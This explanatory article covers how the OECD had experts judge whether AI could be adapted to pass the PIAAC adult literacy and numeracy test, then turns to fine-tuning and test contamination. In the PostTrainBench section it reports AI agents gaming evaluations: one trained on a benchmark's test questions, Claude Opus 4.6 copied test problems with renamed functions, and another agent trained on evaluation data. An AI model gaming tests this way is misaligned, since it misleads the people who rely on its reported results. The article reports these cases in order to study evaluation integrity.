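# Judging what AI can do now by assuming it could be adapted to a test

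## What does it mean to say that AI could pass a test no system was built for?

Some assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether existing methods could pass a test if a team first spent time and money preparing a program for it. The clearest case comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compares countries' economies and education systems and advises their governments. In 2016 the OECD wanted to know how computers compared with adults at reading, working with numbers and solving problems on a computer. It already tested adults in these skills with its Survey of Adult Skills, which researchers usually call PIAAC after the programme that runs it, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies.

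Nobody had built a computer system to take PIAAC, and the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* points out that there was no reason to expect anyone to have done so. The OECD had no scores to use, so it showed the questions to 11 computer scientists and asked which ones computers could answer. In both this study and a follow-up in 2021–22, the experts were rating a hypothetical program.

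### Three claims about a machine and a test

Two words need fixing first. A *technique* is a published method, such as a type of language model, from which people can build many different programs. A *system* is a working program, made from one or more techniques, to which someone can actually give the test. "AI can pass this test" might then mean any of these:

- A system has passed the test.
- An existing system would pass if someone gave it the test.
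- Someone could build a system that passes, using techniques that are already known.

For its 2016 study, the OECD asked experts what someone could build with current AI techniques. Stuart Elliott, who ran the study, writes in "Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work", an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the experts judged the power of those techniques as demonstrated in research and did not consider whether any existing application could already answer the test questions.

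Each claim needs different evidence. A score shows that a system has passed. To find out whether an existing system would pass, we can run it. But the only sure way to show that someone could build a passing system is to build one, and a failed attempt would not quite refute the claim, since a better team might have succeeded. In practice, the evidence for this last claim is expert opinion. Elliott accepts this as a limit of the study, but responds that prominent researchers who know the literature should be in a good position to judge the state of the art.

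Saying that AI could not pass a test is a much stronger claim than saying that no system has passed it. "No system has passed PIAAC" was trivially true in 2016, because nobody had entered one. "Nobody could build a system that answers this question with today's techniques" rules out every team and every combination of published methods. An expert who says that AI could pass, however, claims less than a test score would show.

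*Adaptation* is the work of fitting an existing technique to a particular test so that a system can pass it, without inventing a new technique. The OECD mentions two ways of doing this. A team can train the system on relevant examples, which is called *fine-tuning* when the model has already had its general training. Or the team can supply *encoded knowledge*, which is information that people write into a system in a form it can use, such as word lists, relations between things, or layouts for tables and charts. The experts also had to keep the imagined project within a limit on money and time, because without one almost any question might count as answerable.

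### Why the OECD asked about what someone could build

AI researchers normally track progress with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a standard numerical score for comparing different systems. The opening chapter of the follow-up report, the OECD's *Setting the stage*, explains why benchmark results were not enough. Benchmarks exist mainly for areas where researchers are currently active, and many skills that matter at work fall outside those areas. They also focus on what the best systems can nearly do, so they give little information about tasks that are much easier or much harder. Expert judgement can fill these gaps. If experts rate AI on a test designed for people, researchers can also compare the ratings with the results of workers of a given age or occupation, because a great many people have already taken the test.

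The OECD asked about systems that someone might build, rather than only those that existed, because of the delay between research and use. Elliott (2017), in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, the full report on the pilot, notes that a new production technology often takes one or more decades to spread widely, and sometimes never does. On this view, the economy of the 2010s showed the effects of computer techniques that were already several decades old, and almost nothing of the effects recent research would have. A child who started school in 2016 would look for a first job around 2030. A survey of the software in use in 2016 would have been a poor guide for a ministry planning that child's education. The pilot therefore concentrated on techniques that researchers had demonstrated but workplaces had not broadly applied.

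The delay gave governments some warning, though perhaps not enough. Elliott observes in Issues in Science and Technology that education systems improve slowly, and that even a decade or two might be too short to develop the skills people would need.

In the same article, Elliott compares the adaptation work to the development effort a large company might pay for to automate reading tasks its workers perform often. An insurer with thousands of clerks answering similar queries from similar documents can commission a system instead of waiting for one to reach the market. If computers need only an ordinary engineering project to perform a task, it would be misleading to tell a government that the task is beyond them.

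This seems reasonable, but inferring that firms could automate this kind of work because someone could build a system that passes PIAAC assumes that the two projects would be about equally hard. The experts imagined a team adapting a technique to PIAAC, which no company wants to automate, whereas the insurer would be adapting one to its own documents. PIAAC's questions resemble tasks that come up in many occupations, but they aren't the actual tasks of any occupation.

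The argument also leaves open whether firms will go ahead. Elliott leaves application and diffusion out of the analysis. In the report's foreword, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, uses driverless cars to illustrate that computers may be able to do a task without taking it on right away.

### What PIAAC tests and how it keeps score

PIAAC covers adults aged 16 to 65. According to the OECD, about 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies took part in the first cycle, between 2011 and 2018, with national samples ranging from about 4,000 to nearly 27,300. People usually take the test at home with a trained interviewer present, and the session, including background questions, lasts one to two hours. In the first cycle, they used a laptop or paper. Everyone in the 2023 survey used a tablet, according to *What PIAAC Measures* from the US National Center for Education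 Statistics (NCES).

The questions are meant to resemble adult life rather than school. In the literacy part, people read job postings, web pages, newspaper articles and emails, and some of the material comes as charts, lists or maps. In the numeracy part, they do things like manage a budget or interpret the kind of figures that appear in the news. The literacy part tests only reading. The OECD's *The Survey of Adult Skills* (2013), the guide to the first survey, says that writing was left out largely because it is so hard to assess reliably across countries. The first cycle had a third part, on solving problems with tools such as email and spreadsheets. The 2016 pilot included it, but the follow-up covered only literacy and numeracy.

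PIAAC scores people and questions on the same 500-point scale. A question's difficulty score depends on the proportion of respondents who get it right. A person's proficiency score depends on how many questions they get right and how difficult those questions are. Someone whose score equals a question's difficulty has a 67% chance of answering it correctly. In an example from the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, a person who scores 300 in literacy has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 250 and a 28% chance at 350.

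The 67% threshold is a convention. Two earlier international surveys, from which PIAAC inherited its score bands, used 80%, according to a note in the OECD guide. The stricter rule places the same question higher on the scale relative to the people taking it, because a person needs more skill to have an 80% chance of answering it correctly than a 67% chance.

For reporting, the OECD cuts the scale into levels. In literacy and numeracy there are six of them: one below Level 1, for scores under 176, then Levels 1 to 4, each 50 points wide, and Level 5 from 376 upwards. The 2013 guide gives these chances of success in literacy for a person in the middle of each of the four central levels:

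| Person's level (score range) | Level 1 questions | Level 2 questions | Level 3 questions | Level 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (176–225) | 78% | 27% | 6% | 2% |
| Level 2 (226–275) | 92% | 63% | 26% | 9% |
| Level 3 (276–325) | 97% | 90% | 68% | 29% |
| Level 4 (326–375) | 99% | 98% | 92% | 65% |

So a level doesn't sharply divide the questions a person can answer from those they can't. An adult in the middle of Level 2 gets about a quarter of the Level 3 questions right. Within a level, people at the bottom answer about half of that level's questions correctly and people at the top about 80%, according to NCES.

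These numbers all describe people. A question is difficult on this scale if adults tend to get it wrong, and the questions may not get harder for a machine in the same order. This matters when someone says that computers read "at Level 2", roughly where the 2016 experts put them. The OECD gives the example of counting the objects in a picture, which is an easy test of counting for an adult but a test of recognising the objects for a program.

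### Two reading questions

Elliott's Issues in Science and Technology article describes two of the literacy questions. In one, at Level 3, test-takers read a web page that explains how to make an international telephone call and must say when a caller needs to use a particular calling code. In the other, at Level 4, they read a list of search results for books about genetically modified foods, with a short description of each, and must identify the book that claims the arguments on both sides of the controversy have problems.

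According to Elliott, half of working-age adults in the United States scored at Level 2 or below in 2012 and could not reliably answer either question, where "reliably" means about two times in three, in line with the 67% rule. Only 12% scored at Level 4 or 5 and could reliably find the right book.

Difficulty depends on the question as much as on the text. The 2013 guide lists five International Calls questions, with difficulty scores from 257 (Level 2) to 324 (the top of Level 3). The four Library Search questions range from 289 (Level 3) to 376 (the bottom of Level 5). A question's score can also change between surveys. The Library Search questions were still in use in 2023, and what appears to be the same question that was rated 376 in the first survey is rated 324, two levels lower, in the OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*.

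Elliott chose these two questions because they require kinds of reading that looked very different to a computer scientist in 2016. For the telephone question, a program can get close to the answer by searching the page for the calling code given in the question, without understanding much of the text. Search fails on the book question because no keyword in it picks out the right book. A reader has to work out what the question is asking and then what each description implies about the book's attitude to both sides. The experts thought that search techniques could handle the first kind of question, but that the full language understanding needed for the second was still out of reach.

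But a program that has found the calling code on the page must still work out in what circumstances a caller should dial it, and in 2016 nobody had set up a program to do that for PIAAC. So whether the telephone question counted as one that computers could answer depended partly on how much further work an expert was prepared to imagine.

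## What exactly were the experts told to assume?

At the start of their meeting, the 2016 panel members decided for themselves how much further work on existing technology to assume when rating the telephone question and the others. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) that the group set these limits to define what it meant to rate current technology when no off-the-shelf system existed. The OECD used the same limits again in December 2021. Some of the experts found them unrealistic or unclear, and the OECD revised its instructions for a second round in September 2022.

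### The original instructions

The OECD told the experts to consider only "current" techniques, meaning available techniques that the research literature covers well enough for someone to describe what they can and can't do. This includes techniques whose only working version is a prototype in a university laboratory. The wording seems to exclude methods that a company has kept secret, since nobody outside the company could describe their limits.

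An expert can apply this rule only to techniques they have heard of, and no one follows the whole field. For the 2016 study, Elliott therefore ran a second count, which he describes in Issues in Science and Technology. He treated a question as answerable if at least three of the 11 experts thought so, in case a few knew of a new technique that the rest had missed.

The experts could then assume "reasonable advance preparation". In the 2021 wording, which Baret and colleagues reproduce, a development team receives detailed information about the types of questions in the test, then builds and refines a system to handle them. For the telephone question, the team might collect many web pages that give instructions, write questions about them and train a language model on the result. It might also give the system a list of telephone terms and how they relate. It is less clear whether the team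 could combine known methods in a way nobody has tried.

The team had USD 1 million and one year, which Elliott describes as roughly a year's work by several people. This limit matters most for projects that use known methods but require an enormous amount of work. For example, writing down by hand all the everyday knowledge an adult brings to a newspaper article would use a well-known technique, but several people could not finish it in a year. Preparing a few thousand practice questions like PIAAC's is much closer to what the limit allows.

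The OECD also told the experts to imagine two systems, one for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions, rather than a separate program for each question. The numeracy system had to handle photographs, maps, tables and graphs as well as text.

This still left open how general the imagined system had to be, which became the main source of disagreement in 2021. According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the full report on the follow-up, one of the more optimistic experts proposed a program that would recognise the type of each question and pass it to a specialised system for that type. This is arguably one system, because a user could give it any numeracy question and get an answer, but it is also a collection of narrow systems.

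The experts had to rate each whole question, including parts that PIAAC does not set out to test. In the counting question, that included recognizing packaged bottles in a photograph. Some experts suggested rating in two stages, first listing the abilities each question requires and then rating AI on each ability. The OECD decided against this because the experts would first have had to agree on a list of abilities. Instead, it added an optional question in 2021 about which parts of a task AI could do. Few experts answered it, and the OECD dropped it from later studies.

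### The assumption in one sentence

The main parts of the instructions fit into a single definition, although the wording here is not the OECD's:

> A question is within current capability if someone could use techniques known at date *t* to build a system that answers it, at a cost of at most *B* and within time *M*.

In the first round of the follow-up, *t* was December 2021, *B* was USD 1 million and *M* was one year. The OECD's instruction about generality also requires the same system to handle every question in the domain.

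Raising any of the three values can add questions to those AI is judged able to answer, but can never remove one. In an invented example, a question asks about a bar chart, and the best technique for reading such charts first appeared in a 2019 paper. Adapting the technique to PIAAC would cost USD 3 million and take eight months. Under the December 2021 rules, AI cannot answer the question because the project is over budget. If *B* is raised to USD 5 million, AI can answer it. If *B* stays at USD 5 million but *M* is cut to six months, AI again cannot answer it. If *t* is set to 2016, AI cannot answer it whatever the budget, because nobody has invented the technique yet. We therefore learn very little from an expert's "can" or "cannot" on this question unless we also know the three values.

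The change in *t* between the two studies was large. In 2018, researchers introduced pre-trained language models such as GPT and BERT, which learn from huge amounts of text before anyone adapts them to a particular task. An expert in 2021 could assume that the imagined team would start from one of these models, but an expert in 2016 could not, however large the team's budget.

Changing *B* makes a difference only where money is the obstacle. A larger budget may let AI answer a question that needs more training examples or more engineers, but not one that needs a new idea, because paying researchers to find the idea would break the rule about current techniques. The experts in 2021 disagreed about whether the literacy test as a whole needed more money or new ideas.

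The time limit is hard to apply because AI research continues while the imagined team works. If a real team started in December 2021 and another laboratory published a much better method the following June, the team would switch to it. The definition doesn't allow the imagined team to do this, because *t* is the date of the rating, and the OECD's phrase "using current techniques" supports the same reading. But an expert who imagines a team working for a year and asks how far it would get may well count the new method without noticing.

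If *B* and *M* are both zero, nobody may do any work, and the question is whether an existing system would already pass. The OECD went to the other extreme in a 2022 study in which experts rated AI on tasks from occupations such as nursing and product design. According to Baret and colleagues, the instructions for that study allowed any level of development effort, as long as the work involved established techniques. This removes *B* and *M* and leaves only *t*. Experts then don't have to estimate costs, but they might answer "yes" for a project so expensive that nobody would undertake it.

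### How the OECD collected the ratings

| | May 2016 | December 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 computer scientists | 11 computer scientists, six of them from 2016 | 4 specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI |
| Domains rated | Literacy, numeracy, problem solving | Literacy (57 questions), numeracy (56 questions) | Numeracy (56 questions) |
| Procedure | Two-day meeting | Online survey, then a four-hour online discussion | Online survey, then an online discussion |
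| Assumed budget | Up to USD 1 million | Up to USD 1 million | That of a major commercial AI project |
| Answers | Yes, Maybe, No | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100%, Don't know | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100%, Don't know |

The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science research, hosted the 2016 meeting and helped pay for the project. Its award was $26,740, according to the foundation's *Comparing the Skill Levels of Computers with the Skills Possessed By Adults*. That is under 3% of the budget the experts were imagining, which partly explains why the OECD asked them about a system instead of commissioning one.

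The 11 computer scientists came from fields such as language processing, computer vision, machine learning and commonsense reasoning. Other computer scientists recommended some of them, and social scientists who study AI and the economy recommended the rest. The experts received the test questions in advance, then spent a two-day meeting rating them individually and discussing the results. The OECD acknowledges that when a particular technique came up, the experts had time to do little more than mention a relevant article.

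For the follow-up, the OECD adapted the *Delphi method*, a procedure for collecting judgements from a group. In a standard Delphi study, people rate separately and anonymously, see how the group answered, and then rate again, repeating this until they agree. Keeping them apart makes it harder for a forceful or famous participant to sway the others, while the feedback lets them learn from one another.

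The experts received the PIAAC questions a week before the survey opened and then had two weeks to complete it. Ten days later they met online, each with a handout that showed their own rating of every question beside the group's average, and spent most of the meeting on the questions they had disagreed about. The OECD allowed more contact than a standard Delphi study would, including a mailing list the experts could use while rating. This was sensible because if only one expert knows of a system that can read a certain kind of table, the others need to hear about it.

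After the meeting, the experts could change their answers, but none of the 11 did. Baret and colleagues suggest that this was because the experts had already explained at the meeting how they would modify their views, and because there were so many questions to go through again. In the Delphi method, the second round of rating is supposed to produce agreement. That round never took place here, so the published ratings from December 2021 record what the experts thought before they talked to each other at the meeting.

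### What the answers meant

In 2016, the experts answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to each question. Their discussion showed that some used "Maybe" to mean they did not know, while others used it to mean a hesitant yes.

The follow-up survey replaced this with the question "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" The scale ran from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") through 50% ("Maybe") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"), with a separate option for "Don't know". An answer of 25% meant AI probably could not do the task. To compare the two studies, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as "No", and 75% and 100% as "Yes".

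An expert who chose 75% was fairly sure that a suitable system could do the task, but was not predicting that the system would succeed three times out of four. These percentages are easy to confuse with the chances of success in PIAAC's own scoring.

In the follow-up ratings, the OECD counted a question as one AI could answer if more than half of the experts who answered yes or no said yes. Its main measure left out "Maybe" and "Don't know", so a question with three experts saying yes, two saying no and six undecided would count as a success for AI. The OECD also calculated versions that gave less weight to hesitant answers or treated "Maybe" as half a yes.

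The survey asked the experts to explain each rating in their own words and to predict how AI would do on the same question in 2026. In the pilot, three of the experts had predicted ten years ahead. The OECD shortened the period to five years because researchers are used to looking three to five years ahead when they apply for grants.

### What the OECD changed in 2022

The 11 experts disagreed so sharply over numeracy in 2021 that the OECD decided to repeat that part of the study. It held a second workshop with some of them to improve the instructions, then recruited four new experts who specialised in mathematical reasoning by AI. One was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose MATH dataset was by then the leading benchmark in the area.

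The experts at the workshop objected that the USD 1 million budget was too small. They proposed that the imagined effort should match a major commercial AI development project, which would be closer to how the field works, and the OECD accepted this. The complaint was fair, but the new limit is much vaguer than the old one. Two experts who agree about everything technical could give different ratings because one pictures a project costing USD 10 million and the other a project costing ten times that. The new instructions still allowed a period for preparation, which the OECD later concluded was too long for a field that was changing so quickly.

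The OECD's revised instructions also let the experts imagine changing a task's format to remove trivial obstacles, provided the change didn't affect the abilities the test was meant to measure. Some PIAAC questions require the test-taker to click on an answer, others to type one or highlight a passage of text. The experts pointed out that a program might work out the right answer but fail at an action like clicking. Such a failure would not measure its numeracy.

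This rule clearly allows a program to type "B" instead of clicking on option B. It does not allow replacing a graph with a typed list of its values, because reading graphs is part of what PIAAC means by numeracy. The bottle question is less obvious. Telling the program how many bottles are in the photograph would answer the question for it, but one could argue for supplying a clearer picture, since the test is not meant to measure eyesight.

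The other two changes dealt with the breadth of the imagined system. The experts had asked for more information about what PIAAC covers, so the OECD gave them a summary of the test's official framework, which defines the skills and describes the kinds of questions. It also gave them nine sample questions in different formats and at low, medium and high difficulty. The OECD would have liked to provide more, but PIAAC has only a limited stock of questions.

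The nine samples were meant to show the experts what the system was for before they rated all 56 questions. Baret and colleagues compare the samples to a representative set of training data, from which an expert could imagine the machine-learning system someone might develop. Designing a system around nine varied examples makes an expert think about similar questions that the team has not seen, rather than invent a separate trick for each question, as the full list would allow.

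Finally, the OECD asked each expert to describe a system that could take on the whole numeracy test, and then to rate how well that system would do on each question. In the 2021 discussion, the experts had often argued about how to build a system for such varied tasks, and there had not been time for everyone to explain what they had in mind. Written descriptions would help the experts see when they were rating different systems. The descriptions would also remind them to assume one system for the whole test, an instruction some of the first group had not followed. The OECD used the revised approach again in a later study with science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds.

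The four specialists said that the new instructions were clear, but their ratings still differed widely. The OECD's main numeracy results combine these ratings with those of the original 11 experts, so they mix two values of *t*, nine months apart, and two values of *B*. Between those two dates, Google released Minerva, a large language model fine-tuned for quantitative problems. The OECD compared the two groups, found broadly similar overall results, and concluded that neither the new instructions nor the new expertise had made a substantial difference. This gives some support for combining the ratings, but with only four people in the second group, one unusually optimistic or pessimistic expert could have hidden a real effect.

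## How does training on relevant examples fit a model to a test?

The OECD's imagined team would most likely start by fine-tuning a language model that another organisation had trained. The instructions included only a few words about preparation, so each expert had to guess how many practice questions the team could get and how closely they would resemble the real ones.

### From practice questions to a changed model

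Suppose the team first writes 1,200 question-and-answer pairs about web pages like the one in the telephone question. It then trains the model on 800 of them and holds back the other 400.

Given a web page and a question, a language model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to calculate the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the correct answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's probability is 0.36.

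Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the correct answers more probable. A *loss function* measures how far the model still has to go:

> *L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; *θ*)

Here *θ* is all the weights, *N* is the number of training pairs, *xᵢ* is a question with its web page, and *yᵢ* is the correct answer. *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; *θ*) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. If the model assigned every correct answer a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

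In an invented example with three question-answer pairs, the model initially gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.61 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 1.77. After training, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the loss is 0.55. Doubling a probability always takes 0.69 off that question's loss, so going from 5% to 10% lowers the loss as much as going from 50% to 100%. Training therefore pushes hardest to raise the lowest probabilities, including those of any answers the team wrote down wrongly.

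To reduce the loss, the training program calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower it, then moves each weight slightly in the helpful direction:

> *θ*_new = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

The gradient, ∇*L*, contains the result of that calculation for every weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of pairs at a time, without anyone writing a rule about calling codes. LoRA, a popular shortcut published in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller number of additional ones, so training needs less computer memory.

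Suppose the finished model answers 95% of the 800 training questions correctly. This is weak evidence that it can answer new ones, because it may have memorised the training questions. The team has also compared ten versions of the training on 200 of the questions it held back, where the best version scored 68%. The best of ten probably scored slightly too high by chance on those particular questions. On the last 200 questions, which the team has not used before, the same version scores 63%. The original model scored 45% on them, so the gain is 18 points.

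With 200 questions, chance could easily move the 63% by 7 points in either direction. The PIAAC literacy test had only 57 questions in the OECD's follow-up, which would make the margin about 13 points. The team also wrote the held-back questions at the same time and in the same way as the training questions, so however many there are, the score on them predicts the PIAAC score only if the team has imitated PIAAC well.

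### How close can the practice questions get?

"Relevant examples" could mean any of the following for the telephone question:

| What the training examples share with the test | Example |
|---|---|
| The skill | Newspaper articles and leaflets, with questions about what they say |
| The format | Other web pages of instructions, with questions about when to follow each one |
| Nearly everything | The same page about international calls, with different countries and codes and a reworded question |
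| The question itself | The actual page and question, with the correct answer |

The OECD's imagined team knows the types of questions in the test, so it can certainly use examples from the first two rows. The last row is contamination, which would defeat the purpose of the exercise because a system could match any reader's score by looking up stored answers.

Researchers sometimes count training on examples of the same task as contamination too. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish this from training on the test data itself. They compared 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. A model was more likely to beat a program that always gives the most common answer if the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data. They also checked whether newer datasets were harder, which could explain part of the difference, and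 found no link between release date and how well fine-tuned models did on the same datasets.

Whether such exposure is a problem depends on what someone claims the score shows. Li and Flanigan were examining claims that models could do a task after seeing few or no examples of it, and earlier exposure makes those claims false. The OECD's imagined team, by contrast, is supposed to train a model on examples of the task, so if the model has already seen some, part of the team's preparation is already done.

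People disagree about the third row. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents fine-tune small models for particular benchmarks. An *agent* here is a language model connected to tools, so that it can write and run programs and search the web over many steps. The rules banned training on the test data, and the agents generally showed that they knew this. Another language model that inspected their work still flagged 23 violations. One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and trained its model on them ten times. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, copied programming problems from the test and changed the names of the functions. It also looked up which test questions its model had failed and generated new training examples to target those failures.

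The renamed functions are plainly copies. The examples aimed at failures are harder to classify, since a good teacher also sets more practice on what a pupil got wrong, though normally using last year's exam to find the mistakes. Rank and colleagues counted these examples as contamination, which seems right, because the choice of examples reflects details of this particular test that no new test would share.

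### Test questions already inside the model

A careful team might follow every rule and still begin with a contaminated model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study from November, looked for test questions inside four *base models*, which have had general training but no further training to follow instructions. It uses "benchleaking" for test examples entering the training data and "benchmaxxing" for optimising a model towards a benchmark without using those examples, for instance by training on similar ones or tuning the format of the model's answers. By these definitions, the OECD's imagined team would be benchmaxxing.

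The researchers showed each model a few solved examples from a benchmark, followed by a test question, and removed the settings that normally stop a model once it has answered. A base model tends to continue the pattern by inventing more questions, but some of these models reproduced other questions from the test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a programming problem from the benchmark HumanEval and then reproduced the next four problems in order, including the official solutions and a misspelling of "example" as "examble".

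The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of its text, any answer options or context, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing were allowed, but paraphrases were not. The researchers applied this test to 20 benchmarks, then calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score, which is each model's normal score recalculated with every leaked question marked wrong.

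| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
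| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It is very hard to explain how the model could recite a page of test problems, including a typo, unless it trained on them. We can't tell from this whether Baidu added the problems to the training data deliberately or collected them by accident with other web text.

The percentages are probably too low. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, yet ERNIE's leak rate on it is only 6.1%, presumably because the reference solutions are different and the researchers required an exact match. Near copies of test questions would go uncounted for the same reason. The Anti-Hack scores, by contrast, overcorrect for leaks. ERNIE's score on HumanEval drops from 100 to 3.66, but a model this strong could surely have solved many of those problems without having seen them. Its average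 without the leaks lies somewhere between 68.55 and 85.17, and the study gives no way to tell where.

The evidence from finished agents is less direct. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original versions and 68.0% after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could come from overfitting to the original tasks or from changes that happened to make the tasks harder.

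The same study checked whether Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. It did so while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers asked for its instructions on a melody-harmonising task, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. Music textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, so this example is less convincing than the misspelled "examble".

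### What has changed since 2021

The OECD's experts could already rely on fine-tuning in December 2021, and it is still the main method. Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested used fine-tuning as its primary approach, although the agents could choose any other. But a team today has more ways to prepare a model and no longer has to write most of the examples itself.

The simplest preparation is *few-shot prompting*, which doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts a few solved examples in front of the question, and the model continues the pattern. Researchers had described this method by 2020. Rank and colleagues tested four small base models that averaged 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where random guessing would score 25%. The models often failed to give an answer in the required form. With solved examples in the prompt, and without the special formatting that chat models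 expect, the same models scored 22.6% without having learned any more science. Their average rose from 20.4% to 45.0% on arithmetic problems, but barely changed on BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correctly formed commands to other software.

Teams can also have one model write the training data for another. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researches real professional work, turns it into computer tasks and checks that each task still requires the intended work. A strong "teacher" model attempted each of the resulting 1,535 tasks twice, and the researchers kept 2,852 attempts after filtering. They also removed overlaps with the benchmarks they planned to use. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-weight model on these attempts raised its score by about 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's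 command line.

The attempts averaged 53 rounds of interaction with the computer. A specialist writing one a day by hand would need more than ten years to produce the set, well beyond the several person-years in the OECD's budget. Another company paid to develop the teacher model, just as another organisation would have paid to develop the model that the OECD's imagined team started from.

The newest of the three methods is *reinforcement learning* on questions whose answers a program can check. The team needs only the final answers, not worked solutions. In a version called GRPO, published in 2024, the model attempts the same question several times and a program marks each attempt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is then 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes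 the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, there are no differences and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works best on questions that the model can already answer occasionally.

GRPO would suit PIAAC because many of the test's answers are numbers, clicks or highlighted passages, which a program could mark. The experts of December 2021 could not have assumed GRPO, because it did not exist yet. Agents still rarely use it. Of the agents Rank and colleagues tested, only Claude models tried it, always after ordinary fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

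### Ten hours on one processor

PostTrainBench, the benchmark that Rank and colleagues built around these agents, comes close to running the OECD's thought experiment. It fixes a date, a budget and a time limit, and has agents carry out the adaptation. Each agent receives one of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and one of seven benchmarks. It has internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a processor that companies commonly use to train AI, but gets no starter code, training data or human help. If the inspecting model detects cheating, the attempt gets only the original base model's score.

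In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to prepare Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried it on. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that contained HumanEval's function names. It then started training on about 203,000 examples, which was far too many, and the run timed out after nearly six hours. The model scored 28.7% after training on 20,000 examples, and 37.3% after a final attempt with 30,000 examples, each used twice. The whole process took nine hours and 20 minutes and used USD 4.62 worth of Opus 4.5.

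The agent measured its progress on HumanEval itself, which PostTrainBench allows. An agent can therefore submit whichever version happened to do best on the test, so PostTrainBench scores are more like the 68% in the invented example than the 63%.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1/(*s*_official − *s*_base), where *s*_base is the average score of the base models and *s*_official is that of the versions their developers trained to follow instructions. Benchmarks therefore count for more when the developers' training raised scores less. In the March 2026 paper, the best agent, Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models, 18.1% for the base models with few-shot prompting and 51.1% for the official versions. Few-shot prompting alone produced about two-thirds of the best agent's gain over the base models.

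The agents improved quickly. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol working in OpenAI's standard coding tool. The paper's own system, a set of cooperating agents that use the open Chinese model GLM-5.2, scored 39.0%. It can consult a library of more than 300 papers on training, which its developers compiled beforehand. Its score closes 72% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, compared with 36% in March.

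| Benchmark | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (commands to software) | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
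| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

On BFCL, the agents beat the companies that made the models. The comparison favors the agents, because they only had to pass one test, while the companies wanted a model that was good at many things. It is also easy to train on BFCL's evaluation questions by accident, because the public copy labels them "train". Rank and colleagues caught one agent repeatedly training on them.

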